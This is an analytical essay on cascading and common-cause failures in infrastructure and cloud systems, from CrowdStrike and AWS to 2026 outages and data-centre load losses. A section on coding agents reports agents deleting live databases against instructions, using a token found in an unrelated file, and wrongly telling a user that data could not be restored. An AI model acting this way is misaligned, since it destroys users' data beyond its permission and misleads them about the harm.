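The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crashed millions of Windows devices. According to CrowdStrike's *How To Identify Hosts Possibly Impacted By Windows Crashes* (2024), customers' computers were at risk if they were online and received the update between 04:00 and 06:00 UTC. This was a common-cause failure. Each computer crashed because of the update, not because another computer had crashed, so disconnecting them from each other would not have helped. A staged rollout would have helped,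 but CrowdStrike did not use one for rules of this kind at the time.

Customers and CrowdStrike's staff got many machines working within hours. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows devices running the software were back online. The number of devices online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

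Many companies run their products on computing power and storage rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 19 October 2025, a timing fault disabled DynamoDB, one of AWS's databases, at its data centres in northern Virginia. Engineers fixed the fault in under three hours, but the outage lasted until the following afternoon.

DynamoDB relies on DNS, the internet's address directory, to direct requests to working servers. A program called the Planner regularly writes new lists of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect, and they work independently so that one can carry on if another fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two of these copies came into conflict:

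1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The slow Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor cleared out old lists, as it was supposed to, and deleted the one that was now in use.

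At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main address for the region stopped pointing to any server. The deletion also left the automation in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to fix it. They had found the source of the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25. The fault was a race condition, meaning that the outcome depended on which process finished first. As with CrowdStrike's rules, every earlier success had depended on something nobody was checking, in this case that Enactors finished quickly.

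By then the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. EC2's control software holds a lease on each physical server and has to confirm it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. EC2 cannot start new virtual computers on a server without a current lease. While DynamoDB was down, leases across the region gradually ran out.

When the database came back, the control software tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the software queued new ones. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the control software, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

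### How an overload sustains itself

EC2's collapse was a metastable failure, in which a trigger such as a surge in demand or a software fault overloads a system, and a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 of these failures at 11 organisations. In more than half, the sustaining effect was retries, which are requests that software repeats when it gets no answer.

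A simulation in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how retries do this. A server can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend unanswered requests every four steps. The server can process 140 requests in that time, so if a surge leaves a much longer queue, new requests will time out while they wait. Each then arrives at least twice, which raises the load from 30 to at least 60 per step. The queue therefore grows by 25 or more per step, even though demand has returned to normal. Without retries, the queue would shrink by five requests per step, and a queue of 200 would clear in 40 steps.

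Smaller surges in the same simulation cause only a brief disruption. Two nearly identical surges have completely different outcomes if one is just above a threshold and the other just below it. A tiny difference matters only near that threshold, just as it changes a language model's choice between two words only when their scores are almost the same. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) reports a simulation of a single server in which the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had fallen.

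Companies run their systems close to such thresholds because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 per second with the same database. But if the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000, ten times what it can handle. Aleksey Charapko, one of Huang's co-authors, compared these systems to an upright cereal box in an interview for *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* (Payette, 2025). A slight jolt knocks the box over, and standing it up again takes much more effort.

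Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload is a symptom of a loop in which each component, by trying to stabilise itself, destabilises another. The usual response to a retry storm is to turn customers away, but in their example the server could break the loop just by processing new requests before retries. The 30 new requests would then get immediate answers and cause no further retries, and the server could use its remaining capacity to clear the queue.

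A later stage of the AWS outage fits this account well. A safety mechanism removed working capacity, much as the relays did in 2003. The software that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, began testing new virtual computers before their network settings had arrived. Working equipment failed the check, so the software took it out of service, then restored it when the next check succeeded. This constant switching increased the load on the checking software, which slowed down and caused more equipment to go out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

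The outage officially ended at 2:20 p.m., 14 hours and 32 minutes after it began. Nearly 12 of those hours came after AWS had repaired the original fault. *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* (Goodin, 2025), in Ars Technica, cites more than 17 million user reports of problems at 3,500 organisations, but it gives the outage's length as 15 hours and 32 minutes, which does not match AWS's own times. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 141 AWS services were affected. Virtual computers that were running before the outage kept working, so the damage was greatest for customers who needed to start new ones or who depended on the affected services.

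AWS knew about this type of failure. Huang and colleagues attribute at least four of its 15 major outages in the preceding decade to metastable failure. One of the four, in September 2015, also involved DynamoDB in the same region, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* confirms. Charapko says that, as far as he is aware, AWS has a team dedicated to the problem. Even so, its engineers had no recovery procedure for the component that collapsed.

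### The five cases compared

| Case | How it spread | Recovery | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | Cascade, made faster by a weakness common to many relays | Up to four days; over a week of rolling blackouts in Ontario | Yes: overgrown trees and earlier alarm failures |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Cascade between traders and markets | Prices largely recovered the same afternoon | Only general signs, such as a shortage of buyers |
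| Knight Capital, 2012 | Neither: one server repeated an error | Faulty orders lasted 45 minutes; the loss was permanent | Yes: dozens of error messages |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Common cause | About 99% of devices back in ten days | None reported |
| AWS, 2025 | Cascade, including a metastable failure | 14.5 hours, nearly 12 of them after the original repair | Yes for the type of failure, not for the timing fault |

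Recovery time depended on whether the failure had damaged or disabled something needed for the repair, and had little to do with how long the original fault lasted. CrowdStrike's bad update was a problem for two hours but took days to clear up, because many computers could not just download the correction. Market prices could rebound within minutes because traders only had to start buying again.

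People had time to act in some of these cases but not in others. FirstEnergy had an hour between the first tree contact and the loss of Sammis-Star, and Knight received error messages before trading began. Neither failure was tightly coupled at that stage. The Flash Crash and the last minutes of the blackout were tightly coupled, so only automatic equipment could respond in time.

### The selection problem

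These five failures are well known because they grew large, so they can't show how often small faults grow large. CrowdStrike published an analysis of the update that crashed millions of computers, but it had no reason to publish one for each earlier update with the same mismatch, because those updates worked. FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed before without a blackout, and that is on record only because investigators of the later blackout asked about it.

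The same difficulty affects larger collections of cases. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures "severe enough to warrant public incident reports" (the 22nd came from inside Twitter). Their figure of four in 15 is a share of major AWS outages and cannot be used as the chance that an overload will sustain itself, because nobody counted the overloads that cleared within a minute. The power-line records discussed earlier are more complete because they include the cascades that stopped at once, which were the majority.

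Warnings are particularly easy to overrate in hindsight. Suppose 100 utilities all have overgrown trees under their lines, and one of them has a blackout. Investigators who examine only that blackout will find overgrown trees behind it, although the other 99 utilities had overgrown trees and no blackout. Similarly, how much the error messages at Knight should have worried the firm before it lost $460 million depends on how many similar messages it received on ordinary days.

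Two governments investigated the 2003 blackout and a regulator investigated Knight, while the accounts of the CrowdStrike and AWS failures come from the companies themselves. Both were frank about technical details, but outsiders can't easily tell what they left out.

Individual cases are much better evidence that something can happen than of how often it happens. One case is enough to refute the belief that a long run of successful updates makes the next one safe, or that a system recovers once the original fault is gone. Estimating a rate also requires counting the occasions when nothing went wrong. Most reports of AI incidents don't include that count, although Anthropic's first review of its misconfigured tests did.

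## The outages of November 2026 and the part AI played

Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November 2026 and took almost a day to recover. The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide because its radar and radio links had become unreliable. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that on 16 November a technology problem briefly delayed United Airlines' flights and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase held up transactions with other banks. Apple and Workday, which sells personnel software, also had failures in the same period. Many people online blamed AI agents. Neither of the two largest failures involved an AI agent, according to the fairly detailed explanations now available, but AI may still have contributed less directly.

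### Microsoft's gateway servers

People reach Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, through gateway servers. In July, Microsoft changed the Windows software on these servers to fix an earlier problem, but the change contained a latent fault. Under heavy load, processes could queue for the same locked resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores.

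According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Microsoft had released the change gradually over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But a staged rollout exposes only the faults that occur under the conditions during the rollout. Similarly, CrowdStrike's earlier updates had worked because none of them used the missing field.

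Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), issued on 20 November, names three ordinary conditions that together exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The company says this combination would not have caused a disruption without the defect. In its preliminary report five days earlier, the company had attributed the missing capacity (nearly 14% of the total) to an unrelated issue from the day before.

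The Teams traffic moved about 15 hours before the outage, and isolated servers then began to fail in some regions. Whenever a server stopped responding, software automatically sent its traffic to working servers, which could overload them. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 servers share 6,850 requests per second equally, and the fault makes any server lock up above 80. With all 100 running, each handles 68.5, and up to 14 can fail without pushing the rest over the limit. If 14 are already out of service, each of the others handles 79.7. One more failure raises this to 80.6, which is too much for all 85 that remain.

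In this example, the reproduction number jumps from 0 to 85 when the spare capacity runs out. Real traffic is less evenly spread, so the actual collapse was slower, but more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. Microsoft had separated its regions to contain such failures, but the separation did not work because of "a separate issue", according to the preliminary report. The failure cascaded among servers that shared a weakness, much as it did among the relays in the 2003 blackout.

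Engineers took about three hours to establish that the servers were overloaded because many others were missing, not because more people were using the service. Restarted servers failed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them, which made this a metastable failure. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. They began installing it 15 hours into the outage and brought servers back in batches, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

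The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, ranks it among the biggest in the history of Microsoft 365. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) relays the final report's finding that some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and their senders received failure notices. This corrected Office Watch's earlier assurance that no email was lost. The outage also delayed a security feature that removes malicious messages after delivery.

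### The halt to departures

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, radar and radio signals became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. Normal traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m., making this the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026).

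The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised its older equipment. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA then switched off the function responsible on more than 60 similar routers.

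Boggs (2026) reported in *What caused the FAA ground stop?* that officials first cited a faulty router and routine maintenance. The explanation changed several times over the next two weeks. Most of the versions below appear in Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

| Date | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Sean Duffy, Transportation Secretary | Contractor error or faulty equipment |
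| 15 November | FAA | A flood of connection attempts, with the root cause still under investigation |
| Later in November | The router's maker | The router worked as its installer had configured it |
| 30 November | L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and moving a circuit from copper to fibre made this worse |
| 1 December | Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | A technician forced through an installation on a flawed fibre line |

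Bedford's account to a committee of Congress is the latest official finding. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the details. Technicians tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. On 13 November it was still hard to configure because of the flaw in the line, but a technician went ahead with the installation. This flooded a backup copper line with signalling, and the flood spread across the network. At times controllers lost signals on both their primary and their backup lines, so the backups did not fail independently. Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026) relays a CNN report in which an unnamed source said investigators had already recreated the fault in a laboratory.

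L3Harris and Bedford may both be right, since a bad line could have exposed an incompatibility between routers. But their explanations lead to different remedies. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change its software, whereas Bedford's account suggests that the installation should have stopped when the router would not configure properly. L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, so the failed attempt in October may have been a less obvious warning than it looks. There is no public figure for how many of those upgrades also failed at the first attempt.

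The number of cancelled flights is also uncertain. The FAA counted about 12,462 and cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them. By early December, an Agence France-Presse report in Gulf News, *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel*, gave the figure as 16,000. The higher number may include cancellations on later days, because airlines were still moving crews and aircraft back into position after the weekend.

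### Coincidence

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told Walker that people see patterns whether or not they exist and tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb said the incidents had very little in common and that "No one notices when things go right."

Figures from Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services, support both sides. It received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year, but counted only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five. These figures are compatible because a single failure at a service as widely used as Outlook can produce an enormous number of reports.

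Clusters are also common when events occur at random. At a rate of five major outages every 30 days, about one five-day period in twenty would contain three or more. A year has 73 such periods, so about four clusters of this kind would be normal.

This calculation ignores how exceptional the two main failures were. The United States has had only three nationwide ground stops in the past 25 years, so the chance of one in any given week is about 1 in 435. But many other failures, such as a telephone network or payment system going down, would have looked just as suspicious in the same week as the Microsoft outage. The causes are better evidence than the odds, and nobody has found a connection between a change to Microsoft's servers in July and a router in rural Arkansas.

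### Hacking and old equipment

There is little evidence that hacking caused the outages. *Outlook outage* (Cabral and Combs, 2026) reports that the FAA found no indication of a cyberattack and that Microsoft ruled out hackers. Both organisations have also identified specific faults that explain the outages.

The failure behind the ground stop started with the installation of new equipment, during a project to replace the old. L3Harris had completed more than 70% of the planned move from copper to fibre, and a network partway through such a change may contain combinations of equipment that nobody has tested together. President Trump blamed an "ancient" air traffic control system. The flood overwhelmed older parts of the network, so age probably made the failure worse. But the administration has an interest in blaming old equipment, since Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA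 to $50 billion after the failure. Old equipment can't explain the Microsoft outage, in which newer servers were more vulnerable than older ones.

### Patching and AI-written code

Walker describes two ways AI may have contributed to the outages without any hacking. First, AI models can find and exploit software flaws very quickly, so organisations are rushing to patch their systems before the flaws are exploited, and any patch can introduce a new fault. Second, AI helps engineers write code faster than anyone can review it.

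Patching did increase in 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621 new vulnerabilities in Microsoft's July release, and the total for 2026 had already passed that of any full year in the previous two decades. The faulty gateway change also dates from July, but the timing is weak evidence that the two are connected. Microsoft wrote the change specifically for its gateway servers, has said only that it fixed "a previous issue", and took several weeks to release it. The count does not show how many of the 621 flaws AI had found, or that anyone hurried the gateway fix. Walker writes that most of the outages have been attributed to patching, but among the causes she lists, only Microsoft's clearly involved a fix.

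Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages. Fong-Jones disagreed, saying the outages were cascading failures of a kind that is decades old and has nothing to do with AI-written code. She is right that the mechanism is old, but the original faults could still have come from AI, because a bug written by either a person or an AI model can start a cascade. No evidence has emerged that AI wrote the July fix. Microsoft's load tests would probably have missed the fault in either case, because they used the wrong hardware.

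David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, complains more broadly that organisations are cutting cross-checks and stress tests to work faster and more cheaply. The forced router installation seems to fit this complaint. Microsoft's case fits less well, since the company did run load tests and a staged rollout. Neither case shows that AI caused any haste.

### Direct cause or added pressure

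AI would be a direct cause of an outage if an agent had taken the action that started it, or if a model had written the faulty code. AI agents have broken live systems in other incidents, but nothing suggests that one did so in these outages. If a model turned out to have written the July fix, AI would count as a direct cause of the Microsoft outage.

The claim that AI added pressure is about how often outages happen, so no single investigation can confirm or refute it. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 software changes a month and one in 10,000 causes a serious outage. It should expect one serious outage a month. If AI triples the number of changes and each is as safe as before, it should expect three. An investigator might find an ordinary human mistake behind each of the three, even though AI was the reason there were three instead of one. AI could also make each change safer by finding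 bugs before release, and the total might then fall. Slowing the pace of changes would leave known security flaws open for longer.

Downdetector's 30-day count of three major outages is lower than usual, so it shows no sign of such a rise. But this is weak evidence, because even if the true rate were still five a month, about a quarter of months would have three or fewer by chance. The count is also a poor guide to the effects of recent patches, since the Microsoft fault took more than three months to cause an outage. If this summer's rush introduced similar faults elsewhere, the conditions that would expose some of them may not have occurred yet.

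## AI inside critical infrastructure

Many infrastructure companies use AI, although the official explanations for the two largest outages of November 2026 don't involve it. The AI sometimes advises the people who run the equipment and sometimes controls the equipment directly. Operators can reject bad advice if they notice the mistake in time, but a bad command from an AI in direct control takes effect at once.

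In 2016 an AI system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 Google let the system apply the settings itself, within limits that separate software checked, and staff could still switch it off. Power companies use AI forecasts of demand and wind as advice, while some grid batteries charge and discharge under automatic control. Water companies also use AI for advice, to look for leaks and failing pumps. Driverless taxis are the clearest example of direct control in transport. On the internet, direct control is routine because software has to accept or block requests much faster than a person could review them.

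Advice can still be critical. The alarm program that stalled before the 2003 blackout controlled nothing, but operators relied on it.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) says industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring it, though he runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems. The number of utilities that let AI operate equipment without a person's approval would be a more useful measure of the risk.

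### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its defences is a machine-learning model that scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. A "feature file" lists the traits the model should consider. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

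On 18 November 2025 this file caused the company's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) describes what happened:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the permissions on a database so that users could see details of underlying tables they could already use.
2. The query that built the feature file asked for a list of columns without saying which database it meant. It now received the columns from two databases, so the file contained duplicates.
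3. The software on Cloudflare's servers had reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file contained more than 200.
4. The software had no way to handle this error and crashed, so visitors to many websites saw an error page.

Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled from 60 to exceed the limit.

A staged rollout made the fault harder to find. The permission change was reaching the database's machines gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which machine had run the query. Each file went to the entire network within minutes, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down by coincidence. They eventually stopped distributing new files and restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing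 by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

The Cloudflare incident was a common-cause failure, in which every server received the same bad file, much as CrowdStrike's customers had received the same bad rule 16 months earlier. The model itself was not at fault. AI contributed mainly because the model needed fresh data, which Cloudflare supplied by sending files to all its servers at once.

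Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore blocked people too, and websites that ignored the scores were unaffected. The crash was much more disruptive overall, but easier to notice than a wrong score.

After the repair, a backlog of logins and retries overloaded Cloudflare's control panel for another 50 minutes, until engineers increased its capacity. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own files as strictly as those from customers, and to add more switches that can turn off a feature worldwide.

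### Data centres that leave the grid together

AI needs electricity, and grid operators increasingly need AI, so a failure in either could spread to the other. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, expect failures to spread mostly upwards from power and hardware to the models and agents that depend on them. A failure spread this way in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many requests came at once that they backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

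At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of data centres. The failure caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment correctly disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports six short circuits in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

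Data centres protect their computers by switching to batteries or generators when the voltage dips. Many switch back within moments, but some count the dips and, typically after three in a minute, stay on their own power until somebody reconnects them by hand. In one incident, the dips came in three pairs, and the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours, out of about 1,500 MW lost in total. If the pairs had been more than a minute apart, no minute would have contained three dips and the counters would not have tripped.

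According to *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), the lost demand was spread over about 60 connection points, none of which lost more than 85 MW. The data centres disconnected together because they were exposed to the same dips and had similar settings. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an opinion article in POWER Magazine, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames the practice of copying designs from one site to the next. Although switching to batteries burdens the grid, he argues that no individual setting was wrong, because a data centre loses almost nothing by switching and could lose a great deal if its computers went down.

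When demand disappears, power stations briefly produce more than customers use, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC comparing this to "a large nuclear power plant coming on-line immediately and unexpectedly". The grid coped in 2024, when its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and operators switched off equipment that normally supports the voltage. Shedding demand could have prevented the 2003 blackout because that grid was overloaded, but it disturbs a balanced grid.

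### A larger event in July 2026

Similar losses followed, including two above 1,000 MW and many above 100 MW in 2025, according to NERC figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Utility Dive reports that NERC puts the larger of two losses in February 2025 at 1,800 MW. PJM, the regional grid operator, gives about 1,500 MW for what appears to be the same event.

The largest disconnection came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, again after a fault on a single line in northern Virginia. PJM reports that data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8%. This is slightly less than the two disconnections combined, perhaps because some sites had already reconnected.

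The first wave was a common-cause failure, like the one in 2024, but the second was a cascade. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 MW in the second, which is a rough reproduction number for the event. PJM reports no third wave. A single event is a poor basis for predicting the next one, because the sites that tripped may have been unusually sensitive, and a larger first loss would raise the voltage more.

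PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the grid suffered no serious harm. The concern is that future losses could be larger as computing load grows. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). The July loss was equivalent to 38% of the present total. The same share of the forecast 40,000 MW would be about 15,000 MW, although the new sites will not all be in one area and will probably have to meet stricter rules.

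These figures cover data centres in general, and NERC's review of the 2024 event does not separate AI from other computing. Training AI models creates a more specific problem because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, which can make a site's demand swing sharply within seconds. NERC has warned of a "high impact" risk from such swings, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

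### New rules for data centres

NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted the load losses. When it asked utilities how they dealt with large computing sites, it found that most lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it therefore set out seven actions in *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Among other things, utilities should obtain each site's protection settings, test the site before it opens, install devices that record its behaviour during faults, and make sure control rooms can contact it. Utilities had to report their progress, but the actions were voluntary.

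Phone calls can help with reconnection but not with the initial loss. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) notes that these events happen within seconds and leave little or no room for a real-time response. Because of this tight coupling, the protection has to be in the settings beforehand.

On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the draft covered sites of 50 MW or more. The first standards will not require data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips, which engineers call ride-through. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027, but in November PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules, effective from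 16 January 2027. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC also sent FERC a proposal that month.

PJM says its rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. Existing sites would have a year to comply, which may be difficult for some. Savalia supports ride-through but warns that certain equipment cannot do it and that some design changes take years. He also wants utilities to publish the timing of their reconnection attempts, because data centres can't coordinate their settings with those attempts without it. Wind and solar farms used to disconnect too readily for similar reasons, and voluntary guidelines for them preceded mandatory standards.

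### Failures that pass back and forth

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known mathematical model of mutual dependence. The model pairs each node in one network, such as a power grid, with a node in another, such as the communications system that controls the grid. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own network.

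Suppose an accident destroys some power nodes. The communications nodes paired with them fail too, which may cut other communications nodes off from the main cluster. Those nodes then fail, along with the power nodes paired with them, and failures spread back and forth between the two networks until the spread stops or no working nodes are left.

For large random networks, the share of nodes that finally survives, P, satisfies

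P = p·(1 − e^(−kP))²,

where p is the share of nodes that escaped the original accident and k is the average number of links per node. The expression 1 − e^(−kP) is the chance that a node has at least one link to the surviving cluster. It is squared because both the node and its partner need such a link. For a single network there is no square.

With four links per node, losing 38% of the nodes eventually leaves about 37% working, while losing 39% leaves none. A single network of the same kind would still have 54% working after losing 39%, and would shrink gradually as the losses grew. Dependence between networks therefore makes collapse happen earlier and much more suddenly.

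In a real power grid, a region cut off from the main network can keep its power on if it has enough generation, as most of New England did in 2003. Communications also help operators stop a cascade, for instance by cutting demand in the right place. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) included these effects and found that closer coupling between power and communications made the system less vulnerable in all but the most extreme version of the model. The benefit depends on limiting how easily a failure in one network can disable the other.

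Batteries and generators provide such a limit for data centres by keeping the computers running when the grid fails. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruptions in data centres could set off cascading failures in other critical systems. The sites in the Virginia events kept working throughout, so those events are not examples of this. For failures to spread from the grid to data centres and back, a grid fault would have to disable an AI service that the grid itself needed. That scenario remains conjecture, and a utility can make it less likely by keeping a way to operate without the service.

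### Coding agents that broke live systems

A coding agent with permission to change a system can damage it without any cascade. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

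In December 2025 an AWS tool that shows customers their costs failed in one of the company's regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported two months later that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also began requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

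In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running a Claude model, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the firm's founder, Jer Crane, the agent had a credential problem during a routine task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The volume also held the backups, so one command deleted both the database and its backups. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

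Amazon's explanation is probably half right, though it is also convenient for a company that sells Kiro. Permissions determine how much damage an agent can do, and they are easier to fix than its judgement. But an experienced engineer would be less likely to delete a live environment to solve a small problem, so the agent's choice matters too. None of these systems was critical infrastructure, but the cases show that agents sometimes take destructive steps that nobody requested. An agent with similar permissions at a water company could presumably do the same.

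### Acting before systems are hard to change

Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They argue that the stakes are higher with AI because an AI failure at a bank may cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while one in a utility's control system could cut off power or water. They also expect AI to replace some of the workers who could otherwise step in when it fails.

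They recommend that governments and companies start applying established practices for introducing risky technology now, before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes too expensive. Data centres support their point about cost, since PJM is now asking existing sites to change equipment that their owners could have specified differently at the start. But acting early is difficult, and nobody wrote a rule about counting voltage dips before 2024, because planners did not know that the counters mattered.

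Delaying the use of AI can also do harm, because AI can prevent failures. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) at Meta trained models to predict which software changes would cause serious incidents. In tests on past changes, holding back the riskiest 10% would have caught about 28% of the incidents with a simple statistical model and about 42% with a language model, compared with 10% if the changes were chosen at random. The tests do not show how many incidents Meta avoided in practice, and more than half would still have got through. The predictions are advisory, so an engineer can examine a flagged change and release it anyway.

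## Small errors in military warning and weapons systems

Unlike a power failure, a nuclear missile launch cannot be reversed. Official investigations and declassified papers describe several small faults in military computers that produced false warnings of attack or sent weapons astray. Those computers were far simpler than today's AI, but armed forces are now adding AI to similar chains of sensors, displays and people.

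### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a huge Soviet strike. Test data had entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD recognised and corrected the mistake in three minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

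A test of the computers was using software that simulated an attack, and the software's output reached the regular display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. Press reports said that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

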